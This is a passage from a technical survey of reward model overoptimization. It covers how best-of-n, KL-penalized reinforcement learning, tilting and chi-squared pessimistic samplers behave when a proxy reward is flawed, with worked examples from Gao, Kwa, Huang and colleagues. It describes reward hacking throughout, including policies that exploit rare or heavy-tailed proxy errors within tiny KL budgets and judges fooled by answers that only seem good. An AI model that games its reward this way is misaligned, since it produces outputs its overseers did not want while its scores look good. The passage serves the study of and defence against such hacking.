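The constants a and b differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy. The square root matches the gain of σ√(2·KL) from an exact tilt on normally distributed rewards. The terms with b describe the growing effect of the proxy's errors.

Best-of-n reaches its peak at d = a/(2b) and loses its entire gain at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 3 nats, or about 55 draws, the gain is gone at 12 nats, or about 440,000 draws. In reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at 7.4 times the peak's divergence. The peaks are broad. Best-of-n keeps 91% of its maximum gain at half the best divergence and 83% at double, while reinforcement learning keeps 95% and 92%. If these curves hold, a designer only needs to get the divergence roughly right.

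The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same decline. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize. A small, well-targeted change can also alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget, as the password policy showed. So a budget that was safe for best-of-n is little evidence that the same budget is safe for a trained model.

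In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by GPT-4's judgments and fits these methods with the same curve used for reinforcement learning. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

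### How much divergence a dataset supports

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, derives how much more. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that the proxy comes from M pairwise comparisons, and that a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. With a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

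σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The limit from K is the one given above for normal rewards. The limit from M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, and even a perfect choice among that many normal draws gains at most the amount given by the formula.

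The paper therefore advises increasing K in proportion to log(pM), so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats. The absolute level of K is less certain. For M = 300,000 and p = 1, the upper limit stops rising at 13.3 nats, but the gain that the paper proves achievable stops rising at 6.7. For p = 1%, the figures are 8.7 and 2.0 nats. Designers also can't easily measure p, which is a stylized quantity.

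The theory also predicts that the true reward plateaus rather than declines as the proxy is optimized further. In the paper's construction, the proxy is the correct average of the true reward given the data, so optimizing it further never lowers the true reward on average. A decline requires a proxy with systematic errors, which trained reward models have.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold rewards, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest average gold reward over a range of n, then fitted a straight line in √(log M) to these peaks. With noiseless labels, the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-n and an approximate exponential tilt. With noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences differed from the gold ranking, it explained about 95% or 96%.

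For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well as the square root, which was clearly better only for the two larger proxies. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may come partly from a wider range of topics. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they test the budget rule only indirectly. The experiments did not include trained policies or human labels, so the agreement between best-of-n and tilting is little evidence of whether a model trained by reinforcement learning would follow the same law.

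### Finding the peak

If the true reward has a single peak, a designer can find it by measuring the true reward at several settings. Khalaf and colleagues call the setting at the peak the hacking threshold. They set out to prove that, under best-of-n, best-of-Poisson or an exact tilt, the average true reward changes direction at most once as steering increases, so it can only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

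Their theorem, as printed, covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose that the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the proxy reward and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.20 at n = 1, 0.24 at n = 2, 0.04 at n = 10 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. It changes direction twice as n grows, which contradicts the theorem. The conclusion holds if the average true reward at each proxy percentile changes direction at most once as the percentile rises. That is plausible for a proxy that is reliable except at its highest scores.

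For example, let the true reward equal the proxy percentile, except that a fraction ε of outputs at the very top is worthless. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

n/(n + 1) · (1 − ε)^(n+1)

which peaks near n = 1/√ε. With ε = 5%, the best n is 4, and from n = 14 onward best-of-n is worse than a single draw. With ε at one in a million, the best n is about 1,000. But if each of those rare outputs has a true reward of −10,000 rather than 0, the best n falls to about 9. The threshold therefore depends on how harmful the errors are as well as how common they are.

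For a tilt, the derivative of the average true reward with respect to λ is the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the tilt. This covariance is zero at the threshold, where the average true reward peaks, so a higher proxy reward no longer goes with higher quality among the tilted model's outputs. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, uses a set of outputs with both scores to find where this condition, or the corresponding one for the other samplers, holds.

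In one test, the proxy was set to be wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ averaged a true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In tests with trained proxies, some proxies always favored worse responses, and for those the best λ was zero.

### Pessimistic sampling

The right n can differ between prompts, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know in practice. As before, let δ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs, and let C be the average amplification of a better policy that the designer would like to match. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the true reward of best-of-n falls short of that policy's by at most about

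C/n + δ√n

ignoring constants and logarithms. More draws make it likelier that the batch contains a good answer, but also that an overrated one wins. With C = 10 and δ = 0.01, the two terms are equal at n = 100, where the shortfall is at most about 0.2. At n = 10,000, the bound reaches the full range of the reward and guarantees nothing. The decline is real in some of their examples, where the shortfall does grow roughly like δ√n.

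Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with one based on the average squared change in amplification, known as a chi-squared penalty. The optimal distribution becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − c)/β )

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight on an output now grows linearly with its reward rather than exponentially, so the maximum amplification is at most 1 + R/β instead of e^(R/β). In the password example, the tilt with β = 1/11.9 raised the rare class from one in a million to 13%. With the same β, the chi-squared version raises it to only 13 in a million. It is just as cautious when the rare outputs are good, such as correct proofs that the reference model seldom finds.

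Huang and colleagues estimate c from a batch of draws and then use accept-reject. With the right β, the shortfall is at most about δ√C, or 0.03 in the example above, which matches their earlier lower bound up to a constant. This takes on the order of √C/δ draws, about 300 here, and further draws don't weaken the guarantee. They also cite an earlier proof that a KL-regularized tilt can miss this guarantee whatever the weight.

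In their experiments, the benefit of the pessimistic sampler depended on the quality of the reward model. When the small language model Phi-3-Mini was tested on grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic sampler by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the pessimistic sampler, because the researchers chose the best β but kept n fixed.

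### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL limit may offer no protection at all. Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error has a heavy tail if its chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. For example, let that chance be x⁻³ for x above 1. A policy can pick out the outputs whose errors exceed some high threshold and return them slightly more often:

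| Error threshold | Share of such outputs under the policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

The proxy gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks toward zero. True quality hardly changes, because almost all outputs still follow their original distribution. A designer who watches only the proxy reward and the KL divergence would see a large improvement with almost no divergence.

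Heavy-tailed errors also affect samplers that select for high scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of outputs above a proxy threshold returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" here means that extreme optimization gains nothing, though it may not make outputs worse.

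An exact tilt is much safer when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Because exp(λ(quality + error)) factors into exp(λ·quality) and exp(λ·error), the tilt changes the distribution of quality exactly as it would with a perfect reward. The errors increase the KL divergence but never make average quality fall as λ rises. If quality and error are normal with equal variance, half of the divergence comes from shifting the errors, which does not improve quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that when quality has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as the KL penalty goes to zero.

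The difficult condition to meet is that the error be independent of quality. It is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that quality is standard normal, and that the proxy is exact except for outputs with quality between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Very high proxy scores then come mainly from that middle group, and average quality levels off at 1 instead of continuing to rise. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but higher quality still makes a very high score more likely within the group. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the declines that Gao and colleagues observed.

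Kwa and colleagues tested reward models directly and found no clear sign of heavy tails. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 16,000 texts from a chat model, the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Returning the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They examined two reward models and could not search all possible texts, so these results do not rule out rare, extreme errors elsewhere.

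In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) choose between best-of-n and pessimism for each prompt, based on the distribution of its proxy scores. Their rewards have a maximum, and they call the tail heavy when many responses score close to it, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term differently. The method steers more aggressively when high scores are rare and moves toward the chi-squared rule when they are common. Hsu, Lei and Chen report better results than with fixed strategies in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference tests. But proxy scores alone can't show whether a rare high score is an excellent answer or an error. In the password example, the method would steer aggressively because high scores are rare.

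### Guarantees from caps and held-out labels

Despite these failures, a designer can often establish a useful middle range by combining a cap on amplification with true labels. Suppose experts check 10,000 outputs from the reference model and find none harmful. With 95% confidence, the reference model's rate of harmful outputs is then below 0.03%. The table shows what this bound implies for four samplers, even if the proxy ranks harmful outputs above all others.

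| Sampler | Highest possible rate of harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Exact tilt, λR = 1 | 0.08% |
| Best-of-10 | 0.3% |
| Exact tilt, λR = 5 | 4.4% |
| Any policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats | 100% |

A small weight protects against an imperfect reward if the tilt is exact and the reward has a known range. Designers can create a range by clipping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this may distort the goal. For example, a trading system rewarded on clipped profits gets no extra penalty for losses beyond the clipping limit.

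Tuning the weight against held-out true rewards can locate the peak when errors are common, but labels on the reference model's outputs provide little information about rare errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove this for a surrogate that overrates a set of rare bad outputs, assuming each expert label corrects the surrogate only on the labeled output. Suppose there are 100 such outputs with a combined probability of one in a million, and the weight is high enough that tilting by the uncorrected surrogate returns one of them half the time. Even after 71 million labels on reference outputs, tilting by the corrected surrogate returns a bad output at least 10% of the time, with 95% confidence. With the envelope sampling described earlier, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct all 100. Real corrections usually carry over to similar outputs, which should reduce both label counts. In experiments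 on clinical notes and on sycophancy, labels from envelope sampling reduced reward hacking, while labels on the reference model's outputs did not.

Fresh labels can also extend the useful range during training. Gao and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that retraining the proxy at k evenly spaced points would add b·d·log k to the final gold reward. The estimate assumes the constants stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds.

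All of these methods treat the labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold reward does not capture the further gap between what people label as good and what they actually want. Judges may prefer answers that only appear to meet their needs, so the measured true reward can keep rising after real quality has started to fall.
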